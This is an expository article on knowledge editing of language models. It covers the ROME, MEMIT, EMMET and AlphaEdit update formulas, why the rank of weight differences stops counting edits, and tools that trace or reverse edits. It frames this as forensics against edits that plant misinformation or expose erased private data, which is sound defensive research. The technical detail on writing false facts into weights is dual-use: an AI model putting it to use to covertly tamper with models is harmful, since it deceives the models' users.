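# Separating the individual facts in a language model that has received many knowledge edits

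## What one edit writes into the weights, and what it means to separate many

Knowledge editing methods change what a trained language model outputs about a particular fact without retraining it. Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). An edit replaces the object, for example changing Seattle to Paris. The edited model should then complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris", while its completions for other landmarks stay the same. The methods discussed here compute a matrix and add it to some of the model's weights.

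There are practical reasons to recover an edit from a model's weights. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, show that when developers use editing to erase private data, the change in the weights can expose that data. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, are concerned that someone might use editing to plant misinformation. A single edit is fairly easy to recover because the matrix it adds to the weights has a very simple form. But a thousand edits add up in the same weights, and many different lists of edits could have produced the same total.

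### A layer as a store of keys and values

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector and revises that vector layer by layer. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. A small network called the multilayer perceptron (MLP), or feed-forward layer, then processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, which makes the vector about four times longer, and applies a nonlinear function. It then multiplies the result by a second matrix, the output matrix W, which restores the original length. The model adds this output to the token's vector.

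Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that these two matrices work as a memory. Each row of the first matrix is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and the corresponding row of the second is a value that makes certain next words more likely. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and gave annotators the 25 training snippets that activated each key most strongly. The annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every key, such as text about television shows or text ending in a time range. But a typical input activated hundreds of key-value pairs in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual pair. So what a model learns in training seems to be spread over many pairs.

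Editing methods rely on a coarser version of this idea. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats only the output matrix W as the store. The key k is the whole vector that enters W, and the value is the vector Wk that comes out. For the Space Needle, k is the vector that enters W at the last token of the name. Meng and colleagues chose that position and the middle layers using causal tracing, which scrambles the subject and then restores internal states one at a time. ROME averages k over several runs in which up to ten tokens of random text precede the name, so that k does not depend on one particular sentence.

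The key encodes a lot about the subject and little about the relation. This is partly because of word order. In "The Space Needle is located in", the model processes the last token of the name before it reaches "located". Some prompts put words from the relation first ("The headquarters of ..."), but Sun and colleagues found that keys for the same subject stay highly similar across prompt templates. The key k can therefore identify a fact's subject, but two facts about the Space Needle would have almost the same key.

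### What the ROME update does

Once it has the key, ROME looks for a new value. It runs gradient descent to find a vector v that, when substituted for the MLP's output at that token, makes the model predict "Paris". A second term in the search penalises changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains the same kind of thing. No weights have changed yet. The gap between the new value and the current one, r = v − Wk, is the residual. ROME then adds this matrix to W:

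ΔW = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C is the key covariance, which Meng and colleagues estimated from 100,000 keys of ordinary Wikipedia text. Among all matrices with ΔW k = r, the formula gives the one that disturbs the layer's outputs on ordinary text the least. The squared disturbance, summed over ordinary keys, is the trace of ΔW C ΔWᵀ. Minimising it under the constraint gives ΔW C = Λkᵀ for some column vector Λ, so ΔW = Λ kᵀC⁻¹. Multiplying both sides by k then gives Λ = r / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

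Meng and colleagues derived this formula under the strong assumption that W is already the best least-squares store of whatever the model learned in training. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) derives the same formula by requiring only that existing outputs change as little as possible. So the algebra of an edit would hold even if the key–value picture poorly described how models store facts without editing.

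To see what the factors do, feed the update an arbitrary input x:

ΔW x = r · (kᵀC⁻¹x) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The fraction is a number, so whatever x is, the edit can only add a multiple of r to the output. In this sense the edit has one output direction. The denominator scales the fraction to equal 1 when x is the Space Needle's key, so there the output changes by exactly r. When kᵀC⁻¹x = 0, the fraction is 0 and the edit does not change the output. The fraction depends only on x's component along C⁻¹k, which is the edit's one input direction. The factor C⁻¹ turns that direction away from the ones that ordinary keys use heavily; without it, the edit would affect far more unrelated text.

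Multiplying ΔW by C on the right undoes the tilt and leaves a matrix whose rows are all multiples of k, so calling the input direction "the subject" is nearly exact. Calling the output direction "the new object" is looser. The matrix has no separate component for the relation, so the vector r must encode that the Space Needle *is located in* Paris, and it also contains whatever is needed to cancel the old value.

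### Rank, row space and the singular value decomposition

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows (counting columns gives the same number). Its row space is the set of all vectors that one can build by scaling the rows and adding them up. Take a toy layer with two inputs and two outputs, and let C be the identity matrix so that it drops out of the formula. The first edit has key (1, 0) and residual (2, 1), the second has key (0, 1) and residual (1, 2):

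```
 edit 1      edit 2       sum
 2   0       0   1       2   1
 1   0   +   0   2   =   1   2
```

In the first matrix, both rows are multiples of the key, (1, 0), and both columns are multiples of the residual, (2, 1). The matrix has rank one and its row space is the line through the key, so anyone who sees the matrix can read off both directions. The sum has rank two, which still matches the number of edits, but its row space is the whole plane. That plane contains both keys but doesn't show which directions they are.

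The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one parts σuvᵀ, ordered by their size σ, where the output directions u are perpendicular to one another and so are the input directions v. When the sizes differ, there is only one such set of parts, which makes the SVD a tempting tool for pulling edits apart. Applied to the sum above, it gives:

```
 2   1             1   1              1  -1
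 1   2   =  1.5 ×  1   1   +   0.5 × -1   1
```

The input directions are now (1, 1) and (1, −1), the sum and the difference of the two keys, so neither part is one of the original edits. The edits mixed because their residuals were not perpendicular, even though their keys were.

We can write the weight difference ΔW left by N edits as a product AB, where A has N columns and B has N rows. For any invertible N×N matrix M, (AM)(M⁻¹B) is the same matrix. When N is 1, M is a single number, so only the scale of the factors is ambiguous, but when N is 2 or more, linear algebra on ΔW alone cannot determine their directions either.

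Outside information, such as a list of possible subjects, can help. One can run the model on each name, collect its key, and check whether that key lies in the space that the edits span. The check is useless in the toy example, where every vector lies in the plane, but real layers have many more dimensions. Gupta and colleagues report that in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model common in this literature, ordinary vectors have 1,600 dimensions and keys have 6,400. A hundred edits therefore span at most 100 of the 6,400 dimensions, and the key of an unrelated subject is unlikely to lie in that space.

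Sun and colleagues note that the rank of ΔW generally equals the number of edits if the keys are independent of one another and the residuals are as well. This way of counting edits also has a limit. The output matrix of GPT-2 XL has 1,600 rows, so the rank of ΔW cannot exceed 1,600, however many facts an editor writes into the matrix.

### Batched, sequential and multi-layer edits

How a model receives many edits affects what is left to find in its weights. Batched editing solves for many facts together and writes them in one update. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) built a method for this called MEMIT in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* and used it to write 10,000 facts at once.

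Sequential editing applies updates one after another, each for a single fact or a batch, and computes each update on the model left by the previous ones. If all the edits go into the same matrix W, the keys stay the same, because the model computes them before it applies W. But each new residual r = v − Wk uses the current W, so it includes a correction for whatever earlier edits did at that key. Writing the same facts in a different order will therefore generally produce a different matrix.

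Multi-layer editing spreads each edit over the output matrices of several layers, so one fact leaves a partial trace in each. A change in a lower layer also shifts the keys at the layers above it. MEMIT both batches edits and spreads them over layers. Gupta and colleagues point out that these are separate choices, though readers have tended to treat them as one. One can spread a ROME edit over several layers or confine MEMIT to a single layer. One can also combine sequential, batched and multi-layer editing, for example by applying a long sequence of batches and spreading each over six layers.

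### Four questions

"Separating" the edits in a model can mean several things, and a method that manages one of them may fail at the next. It is useful to put the same questions to every case:

1. How many edits are there?
2. Which subjects do they concern?
3. Which relation and object does each one carry?
4. Can someone remove one edit and leave the others in place?

For a single ROME edit, all four questions can be answered if the original weights are available. ΔW has rank one. The rows of ΔW C give the direction of the key k, which one can compare with the keys of known subjects. Multiplying ΔW by k then gives r, though someone still has to work out what r means. Subtracting ΔW restores the original model. After a thousand edits, subtracting ΔW undoes all of them, and removing only the Space Needle edit requires knowing that edit's contribution to ΔW.

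The fourth question does not simply follow from the first three. Youssef and colleagues treat tracing an edit and reversing it as separate tasks, and their reversal method does not need to know what the edit was. Knowing a subject's name, meanwhile, is not enough to subtract its edit, because the name does not supply r. Removal can also succeed only partly, as when a model stops answering "Paris" but does not go back to "Seattle", so Youssef and colleagues score the two outcomes separately. If the model has other edits, one has to check those too.

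### Three levels of access

How well anyone can answer these questions depends on what they can inspect. With the least access, they see only the model's outputs. Sun and colleagues define a version of this in which an attacker can compare the scores the model assigns to possible next tokens before and after editing, but cannot see any weights. Such an attacker can notice that the answer about the Space Needle has changed only if they think to ask about it.

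At the next level, as in the setting of Youssef and colleagues, they have the edited weights W + ΔW but not the original W, so they cannot isolate ΔW by subtraction. Rank is of little use here, since a trained matrix normally has full or nearly full rank before any edit. They can still compute keys, and they can estimate C at the lowest edited layer, because nothing that feeds into that layer's output matrix has changed.

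Anyone who downloads an open model and later its edited re-release can subtract one set of weights from the other to get ΔW. In this setting, Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows the editing method and its settings, has C, and holds a candidate pool, which is a list of possible subjects and prompts that includes the true ones. The last assumption matters a good deal, because picking a subject from a list is much easier than naming it without one.

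### CounterFact and zsRE

Most of the experiments draw their edits from two datasets. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test edits to which a model initially assigns low probability. It has 21,919 records, each specifying a false fact to write into the model. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Its editing prompt is "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", and it also includes two rephrasings, ten prompts about other institutions in Ankara whose answers should not change, and some openings for free text. When Meng and colleagues applied ROME to GPT-2 XL for 7,500 such records, one edit at a time, the new object became more likely than the old one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases with rephrased prompts. For prompts about neighbouring subjects, such as the other Ankara institutions, the correct answer remained more likely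 than the new object 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. We would expect a small loss like this from the formula, since similar subjects have similar keys and the edit's effect on them is not quite zero.

zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) is an older question-answering set. A record has a question such as "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", an answer (1958), a rewording of the question, and an unrelated question whose answer should not change. In the version that Meng and colleagues used, the requested answers are true. Other versions differ: *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) describes one whose new answers are plausible alternatives sampled from another language model's predictions.

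CounterFact's records cover 20,391 subjects but only 749 objects and 34 relations. A partial answer that names only an edit's subject therefore nearly always identifies the record, while one that names only the object leaves many possible records. There are about 1,500 more records than subjects, so some edits share a subject and have nearly the same key.

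## Ten thousand facts written in one batch

ROME solves for one fact at a time, so writing many facts requires running it repeatedly. On GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, Meng and colleagues found that this works for about ten CounterFact records and begins to fail at 32. They built MEMIT to get past that limit by computing the change for all the facts together, and in 2022 they used it to write 10,000 facts into GPT-J. The form of that computation also determines what someone can later read from the weights, including how many edits they can count.

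### From an exact constraint to least squares

Put the keys of N facts side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and their residuals as the columns of R. Requiring every edit to hit its target exactly, as ROME does for one fact, would mean ΔW K = R. MEMIT treats a miss as a cost instead. It picks the ΔW that minimises

‖ΔW K − R‖² + trace(ΔW C ΔWᵀ)

The first term is the squared gap between the intended changes and the actual ones, summed over the facts. The second is the disturbance to ordinary text, the same quantity that ROME minimises. Setting the derivative to zero gives (ΔW K − R)Kᵀ + ΔW C = 0, and therefore

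ΔW = R Kᵀ(C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

The balance between the two terms depends on the constant λ that scales C. Meng and colleagues set λ to 15,000 for GPT-J. When they raised it, the model kept more of its old behaviour but learned fewer of the new facts, and the combined score peaked when λ was around 10,000.

The same matrix has a second form, which Sun and colleagues use and which makes the comparison with ROME easier:

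ΔW = R (I + G)⁻¹ KᵀC⁻¹, where G = KᵀC⁻¹K

G is the key overlap matrix, with one row and one column per edit. Its diagonal contains the kᵀC⁻¹k values from ROME's denominator, and its other entries measure how much the keys of each pair of edits overlap. For a single fact, MEMIT's formula becomes r kᵀC⁻¹ / (1 + kᵀC⁻¹k), which is ROME's formula with an extra 1 in the denominator, so the edit falls slightly short of the full change r. If kᵀC⁻¹k is 9, the output at the Space Needle's key changes by nine tenths of r.

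Gupta and colleagues describe both methods as versions of one "preservation-memorization" objective: keep the outputs for ordinary keys as they are, and change the outputs at the edited keys to their new values. ROME imposes the second part as a condition, and MEMIT adds it to the cost. Batching does not depend on that choice. To show this, they derived the exact version for many facts and called it EMMET:

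ΔW = R G⁻¹ KᵀC⁻¹

With one fact, this is ROME. With many, it differs from MEMIT only in having G where MEMIT has I + G.

The difference seems to matter little in practice. Gupta and colleagues made 1,000 separate CounterFact edits to a single layer of GPT-J, and ROME and MEMIT both got a combined score of 92.34. This score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the editing prompts, the rephrasings and the neighbouring subjects. EMMET and MEMIT also performed almost identically in batches of up to 10,000. Gupta and colleagues suggest that exactness doesn't help because the key is an average over random prefixes, and so only approximates the fact's true address.

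For large batches, though, a simpler explanation is that EMMET, as tested, was inexact too. G is then close to singular, which makes its inverse numerically unstable, so Gupta and colleagues added 0.1 to each diagonal entry before inverting it. In the pure EMMET formula, scaling C by a weight, as MEMIT does, has no effect because the weight cancels out. With the 0.1 added, EMMET with a weight of 10λ gives the same matrix as MEMIT with a weight of λ. This would also explain why EMMET needed a larger weight than MEMIT to reach the same peak, though Gupta and colleagues attribute the larger weight to EMMET's stricter constraint. The close match in large batches is therefore weak evidence about whether exactness helps.

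In the second form of the formula, ΔW is a sum of N rank-one parts, and the part for edit i is its residual multiplied by row i of (I + G)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹. That row would contain only edit i's own key if no two keys overlapped, but it also contains some of the others when keys are similar. The Space Needle's part therefore depends on which other facts were in the batch, so subtracting it does not leave exactly the matrix MEMIT would have written for the remaining 9,999.

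### One layer after another

The description so far covers one layer, but MEMIT normally edits several. For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues chose layers 3 to 8, where causal tracing had shown that the MLPs matter most for recalling facts.

1. For each fact, MEMIT looks for a vector z to replace the subject's hidden state (the running vector of its last token) after layer 8. Gradient descent adjusts z for 25 steps so that the model predicts the new object after various random prefixes. The change may not exceed three quarters of the length of the original hidden state.
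2. MEMIT starts at layer 3, with six layers left to edit. It takes the gap between z and the current hidden state after layer 8, divides it by six, and uses the result as the fact's residual at layer 3.
3. It collects the keys of all the facts at layer 3, solves the closed form with that layer's own C, and adds ΔW to the output matrix.
4. It runs the prompts through the changed model. The hidden state after layer 8 is now closer to z, and the keys at layer 4 have shifted. MEMIT computes both again, divides the new gap by five, and solves for layer 4.
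5. It continues upwards in the same way. At layer 8 the divisor is one, so that layer's residual is whatever gap remains.

MEMIT finds the target vector z for every fact on the unedited model, before changing any weights. The order of the facts in the batch therefore does not affect the result, unlike in sequential editing. Finding these vectors took 6.54 of the 7.44 hours needed to write 10,000 facts.

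Recomputing the gap lets later layers correct for what earlier layers missed, so the layers may end up with unequal shares of an edit. It also means all 10,000 facts are in all six matrices, at a different set of keys in each, so nobody can isolate a subset of the facts by looking at one layer.

In their ablations, Meng and colleagues found that editing more layers improved all three success rates, and that editing late MLP layers or attention modules instead worked considerably worse. Gupta and colleagues later found that MEMIT confined to one layer could handle batches of up to 1,024 facts in GPT-2 XL, 256 in Llama-2-7B and 4,096 in GPT-J. For larger batches, spreading the edits over several layers helped GPT-2 XL and GPT-J but not Llama-2-7B.

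### The 2022 results

Meng and colleagues first removed CounterFact records that conflicted by assigning two different objects to the same subject and relation. They then edited GPT-J in batches of 17 different sizes, from one fact to 10,000. For comparison, they ran ROME repeatedly, fine-tuned one layer, and used MEND, in which a separately trained network converts gradients into weight changes. The table gives their results at 10,000 edits. The first two columns show how often the new object was more likely than the old one. The third shows how often the correct answer stayed more likely for neighbouring subjects. The last column measures the variety of word sequences in generated text, which drops when a model repeats itself.

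| GPT-J, 10,000 CounterFact edits | Editing prompt | Rephrased prompt | Neighbouring subjects | Text variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% | 622.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% | 293.9 |
| MEND | 15.7% | 18.5% | 83.0% | 618.4 |
| ROME, repeated | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 589.6 |
| MEMIT | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 619.9 |

ROME's three values near 50% are what choosing between the two objects at random would give. MEND barely changed the model. Fine-tuning did slightly better than MEMIT on the editing prompts, but the model could no longer write normal text, so the first column alone is a poor guide. For batches of a few facts, ROME generalised to rephrased prompts better than MEMIT. Meng and colleagues say this is probably because of ROME's exact constraint.

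MEMIT also worked on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, and reached 97.2% on the editing prompts and 82.2% on the rephrasings. On 10,000 zsRE questions, it raised GPT-J's accuracy from 26.4% to 96.7%. The edited model scored 89.7% when the questions were reworded, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. Accuracy on zsRE is a stricter measure than the one for CounterFact, because the right answer has to be the model's top prediction.

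Some relations were harder to edit than others. Among 27 relations with at least 300 records each, every editor had trouble changing the sport that an athlete plays. Meng and colleagues then asked whether it matters which relations share a batch. They made up batches from two relations in equal parts, using four pairs:

- people's citizenship and countries' official languages, where both the subjects and the objects are of different types;
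- athletes' playing positions and people's native languages, where only the objects are;
- the countries where places lie and the countries that products come from, where only the subjects are;
- people's citizenship and the places where they work, where neither are.

In batches of up to 700 facts, each mixture scored close to the average of its two relations edited separately, so mixing relations neither helped nor hurt. But the experiment measured answers to prompts, and it doesn't show whether the facts in a mixed batch are easier to separate in the weights. The algebra gives some reason to think they are, because residuals for countries and for languages should differ more in direction than residuals for two countries.

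### What later work found

The 10,000-fact result has held up on at least one other model. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, used MEMIT to write 10,000 CounterFact records into LLaMA-7B. The new object became more likely in 98.4% of cases, or 80.6% with rephrased prompts, and neighbouring subjects kept the correct answer 76.3% of the time. Their own method, which also edits higher layers, raised the result for rephrased prompts to 85.4%. In one of their zsRE examples, the model edited with MEMIT answered "Canada" when asked where Henry S. LeBlanc was from, but "of course" when asked where he came from.

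The method may look better on GPT-J than it would on other models, because Gupta and colleagues found GPT-J easier to edit than the others they tried. They doubt that it is a good model for judging editing methods. They also measured Llama-2-7B's performance on four general language tasks after one batch of 256 edits, and repeated this with five independent batches. Performance fell by similar amounts under MEMIT and EMMET, so CounterFact's prompts don't detect all of the damage.

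One large batch is also not always the best way to write a given number of facts. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) compared batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 on Llama-3, editing a single layer. One batch of 4,096 gave the worst results for the edits themselves, although larger batches did better on neighbouring subjects. A sequence of batches of 1,024 worked best overall. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), by contrast, MEMIT on Llama-3-8B did best with all the requests in one batch and much worse as the batches shrank. The two results may not conflict, because the scales are so different. One experiment in *The Mirage of Model Editing* split 100 facts into five batches of 20, and the first batch's success rate fell sharply as the later ones were added. A moderately large batch could well work better than either many tiny batches or a single huge one.

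### Why rank stops counting the edits

In a single layer, MEMIT's ΔW is R Kᵀ multiplied by an invertible matrix, which leaves the rank unchanged. That rank is N if the keys are linearly independent and the residuals are too. Sun and colleagues prove that ΔW and C then determine the key space. With 100 such edits to GPT-J and exact arithmetic, subtracting the old weights from the new and computing the rank would give 100.

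With 10,000 edits this no longer works. GPT-J's token vectors have 4,096 dimensions and its keys have 16,384, so an output matrix has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, and its rank cannot exceed 4,096. Ten thousand keys can still be linearly independent, but ten thousand residuals cannot, because they have only 4,096 dimensions. Batches of 5,000 and 10,000 facts could both leave a matrix of rank 4,096, so we could not tell them apart by rank.

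| | Rank can count up to | Keys can be independent up to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 edits | 6,400 edits |
| GPT-J | 4,096 edits | 16,384 edits |

The cap on counting does not limit editing in the same way. An exact solution to ΔW K = R exists whenever the keys are independent, so a single GPT-J layer can in principle hold 16,384 exact edits. A matrix of rank 4,096 can meet 10,000 conditions because R has no higher rank itself. Editors evidently run into trouble for other reasons. Single-layer MEMIT worked on GPT-J up to 4,096 facts, but the next batch size that Gupta and colleagues tried was 10,000, so the limit could lie anywhere between the two. On Llama-2-7B, whose vectors also have 4,096 dimensions, the limit was 256.

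Using all six edited layers doesn't avoid the cap. Each layer has its own ΔW, built from its own keys. Each ΔW would have rank 100 with 100 edits, and at most 4,096 with 10,000. Adding the six ranks together would count the same edits more than once.

Edited subjects are also harder to identify once the number of edits passes the cap. Below the cap, every edited subject's key lies in the row space of ΔW C, so checking a list of names against that space can identify the edited ones. With 10,000 edits, the rows of ΔW C are still combinations of the keys, but 4,096 rows cannot span 10,000 dimensions. An edited subject's key will then usually lie partly outside the row space, so the test no longer gives a clear yes or no.

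Even below the cap, the count can become unreliable if many edits have the same object. For example, Meng and colleagues taught GPT-J which constellation each of 289 stars belongs to, with only 18 constellations in total. The residuals for stars in Orion all have to steer the model towards the word "Orion", so they probably point in similar directions. They won't be identical, since each also has to cancel whatever the model previously output for that star. The exact rank can therefore still be 289, while many of the singular parts are very small.

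Two edits are enough to show the effect. Take the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), let C be the identity matrix, and write the residuals (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) exactly:

```
 edit 1      edit 2        sum
 1   0       0   1         1   1
 0   0   +   0   0.1   =   0   0.1
```

The sum has rank two, but its singular values are about 1.42 and 0.07. The larger component holds what the residuals have in common, and the smaller one holds most of what distinguishes them. Counting only the components of noticeable size, a count sometimes called the effective rank, would therefore give one edit. CounterFact has 749 objects, so a batch of 10,000 records has on average at least 13 edits for each object that appears in it.

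Rounding can also hide small singular parts. Developers often release models in 16-bit numbers, which puts a tiny rounding error into nearly every changed weight. The difference between the two releases can then have full rank even after a few edits. To count the edits, one has to choose a size below which a singular part is probably rounding error. If two edits are very similar, the singular part that distinguishes them may fall below that size.

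### AlphaEdit's projected update

Many experiments on long sequences of edits use AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a variant of MEMIT designed to protect existing knowledge more strictly. MEMIT penalizes changes along the directions that ordinary keys use, while AlphaEdit rules them out.

Fang and colleagues collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀ and decompose K₀K₀ᵀ with an SVD. They discard every direction whose eigenvalue, a measure of how heavily the keys use that direction, is above 0.01. From the remaining directions they build a projector P, a matrix that keeps the part of a vector lying along those directions and sets the rest to zero. If the remaining eigenvalues were exactly zero, a projected change would have no effect at all on the 100,000 keys. With a threshold of 0.01, the effect is only very small. The update for a new batch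 is

ΔW = R KᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K KᵀP + I)⁻¹

where the columns of Kₚ are the keys of all earlier batches. The term with Kₚ penalises changes to facts that the editor has already written. Fang and colleagues give MEMIT the same protection when they apply it in sequence, using R Kᵀ(C + KₚKₚᵀ + K Kᵀ)⁻¹.

For the first batch there is no Kₚ, and AlphaEdit's formula rearranges to R (I + KᵀPK)⁻¹ KᵀP. This is MEMIT's second form with P in place of C⁻¹. C⁻¹ shrinks each direction according to how much ordinary text uses it, while P either keeps a direction whole or removes it. The rank still cannot exceed the number of edits in the batch, and the cap of 4,096 still applies to GPT-J. When reading the keys, multiplying by C undoes C⁻¹, but nothing undoes P, so the part of each key that P removes cannot be recovered from ΔW. Someone testing a list of names would have to project each candidate's key with P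 before comparing it.

Fang and colleagues compared MEMIT and AlphaEdit by writing 2,000 CounterFact facts in batches of 100. With MEMIT, the new object became more likely in 98.6% of cases on GPT-J and 94.7% on GPT-2 XL, but only 65.7% on the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3. AlphaEdit reached about 99% or more on all three. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) got nearly the same success rates at 2,000 edits, but the edited models often generated incoherent text, and they could not tell whether the released code or the editing itself was the cause. At 5,000 edits, the success rate fell to about 50% on all four models they tested. At 10,000, it was back up to 97.8% on GPT-J and had partly recovered on LLaMA3, while the other two models stayed near 50%. They leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation.

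## Tools built to read one edit, applied to many

Counting edits by rank requires the original weights. Youssef and colleagues ask what can be learned from the edited model alone. They built one tool that identifies the new object of an edit and another that undoes the edit, both designed for a single ROME edit. They later ran the second tool on models with 1,000 edits, and it still restored many of the original answers. But it undid the edits as a group, without counting them or identifying any of them.

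### EditScope: reading the new object from a matrix

The tracing tool, EditScope, swaps the usual roles of text and weights. The text stays the same while the weights change:

1. Write one fact at a time into the model with ROME and keep a copy of each edited output matrix. Label each copy with the new object of its fact, such as "Paris".
2. Add five new tokens to the vocabulary, with random starting vectors. They mean nothing, and they are the only input the model gets.
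3. Insert one of the edited matrices into the model, run the five tokens through it, and check how probable the label is as the next word.
4. Adjust the weights of one layer to make the label more probable, but leave the edited matrix itself alone. Then insert the next matrix and repeat.

After training, someone can insert a matrix with an unknown edit and see which word the model predicts.

ROME's formula suggests why this can work. For an input x, the edited matrix gives Wx + a·r, the old output plus a multiple a of the residual r. For a given x, only a·r differs from one training matrix to the next. The tuned layer therefore has to produce an x that makes a large enough whatever the key, so that the rest of the model can turn r into a word. Consistent with this, accuracy was high when Youssef and colleagues tuned the edited layer or an earlier one, and it fell as they moved to later layers,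 which cannot change x.

They trained on 600 matrices from 20 CounterFact relations, then tested on 300 new matrices from the same relations and 330 from 11 relations not in the training set. The table shows how often the model produced the right object, averaged over five runs. r-ROME is an improved variant of ROME.

| | ROME, same relations | ROME, unseen relations | r-ROME, same relations | r-ROME, unseen relations |
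|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% | 96.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% | 94.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 87.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |

An unseen relation can still have a previously seen object, since cities and countries are objects of many CounterFact relations. But accuracy dropped only slightly on a second dataset that Youssef and colleagues built from the YAGO knowledge base, with more varied relations and longer object names.

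They attribute the high accuracy to overfitting, meaning that ROME makes the new object far more probable than the object of an ordinary fact. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues measured this on GPT-2 XL in *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026). The unedited model gave the original object a mean probability of 0.045. After editing, the new object had a mean probability of 0.87 with ROME and 0.61 with MEMIT.

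Each training matrix is the original W plus one edit, so making 600 of them requires the original W, which the defender supposedly doesn't have. The defender could make new edits to the suspect model instead, but then every training matrix would contain the unknown edit and it would never be the label, so training would probably teach the model to ignore it.

Youssef and colleagues also tried to predict the relation. They compressed each edited matrix to 50 numbers and trained a linear classifier on 50 matrices per relation. The classifier was right 99% of the time on GPT-2 XL and 92% on Llama 3 when choosing between two relations. With 30 relations, its accuracy was 65% on GPT-2 XL, 57% on GPT-J and 27% on Llama 3, compared with about 4% for a random baseline. Together, the two tools could recover "located in" and "Paris" from a single edit, but neither identifies the edit's subject, the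 Space Needle.

### Why the tracer stops at one edit

Youssef and colleagues tested EditScope only on matrices containing one edit, so its behavior on many edits has to be predicted from the algebra. If a layer contains N edits, its output for x is Wx + a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + a_N r_N, where rᵢ is the residual of edit i and aᵢ is its weight for x. The five fixed tokens supply only five vectors x, so the later layers receive at most five weighted sums of all the residuals. The model was trained to turn one residual into one word. Given a sum of a thousand residuals, it might output an object that many of the edits share, the object of the edit with the largest weight, or something unrelated.

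One could train a version to list the objects when a matrix contains many edits. But even a perfect list would not show which subject each object belongs to. It would not show the number of edits either, because many CounterFact edits share an object.

The tracer has trouble even with some single edits from other methods. MEMIT and AlphaEdit each changed five matrices in these tests and MEND changed six, so Youssef and colleagues tuned the layer just before the first edited one.

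| Single edits | Same relations | Unseen relations |
|---|---|---|
| MEND, GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| MEND, GPT-J | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 83.4% |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2.8% | 0.1% |

They suggest that AlphaEdit avoids overfitting, which leaves the new object less prominent in the weights. AlphaEdit's projection may also contribute, because the tuned layer may never learn to produce an x along the directions the projection leaves.

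### Undoing an edit by dropping the largest singular parts

The reversal tool needs no training. Youssef and colleagues apply an SVD to the edited matrix, remove the k largest components, and put the rest, which they call a bottom-rank approximation, back into the model. They expected this to reverse the edit because ROME writes its edit so strongly that it should be among the largest components.

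A small example shows when this succeeds. The original matrix has parts of size 1 and 2, and the edit adds to the entry in the top left corner:

```
 original      large edit     small edit
 1   0         10   0         1.5   0
 0   2          0   2         0     2
```

After the large edit, the largest part is the 10. Dropping it removes the edit, along with the original 1. After the small edit, the largest part is still the original 2. Dropping it harms the model and leaves the edit in place, so removing the edit would mean dropping both parts. A real output matrix has thousands of parts, so losing a few original ones does much less harm.

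Youssef and colleagues tested the idea by comparing the singular components of ROME-edited matrices with the true update. They scored each comparison by cosine, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. In their notation, the matrix rows lie in the output space, so the score compares only output directions, not keys.

On GPT-2 XL, the largest part scored 0.98, so it was almost identical to the edit. On GPT-J, the largest scored 0.77 and the second 0.45. On Llama 3, the first four scored 0.20, 0.37, 0.25 and 0.29. These scores are low, but random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically score below 0.02, so an edit to Llama 3 seems to be spread over several of the largest parts. Qwen2.5 resembled GPT-J, with lower scores.

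They then tried every k up to 15 on 310 ROME edits, each in its own copy of the model. An edit counts as reversed if the model's next token matches the original model's. They also recorded how often the model still gave the new object.

| ROME, single edits | Reversed at k = 1 | Best reversal rate | New object remains at that k |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1% | 94.5% (k = 11) | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% (k = 14) | 2.3% |
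| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% (k = 15) | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9% | 62.9% (k = 13) | 26.1% |

The rates at k = 1 are roughly what one would expect from the similarity scores. Dropping one part is nearly enough on GPT-2 XL, but many must be dropped on Llama 3. Where the last two columns fall short of 100%, the model gave an answer that was neither the edited one nor the original. For example, an edit gave the musician Doug Paisley Belgian citizenship. The original Llama 3 continued the prompt with "Canada", and the reversed model with "the United States".

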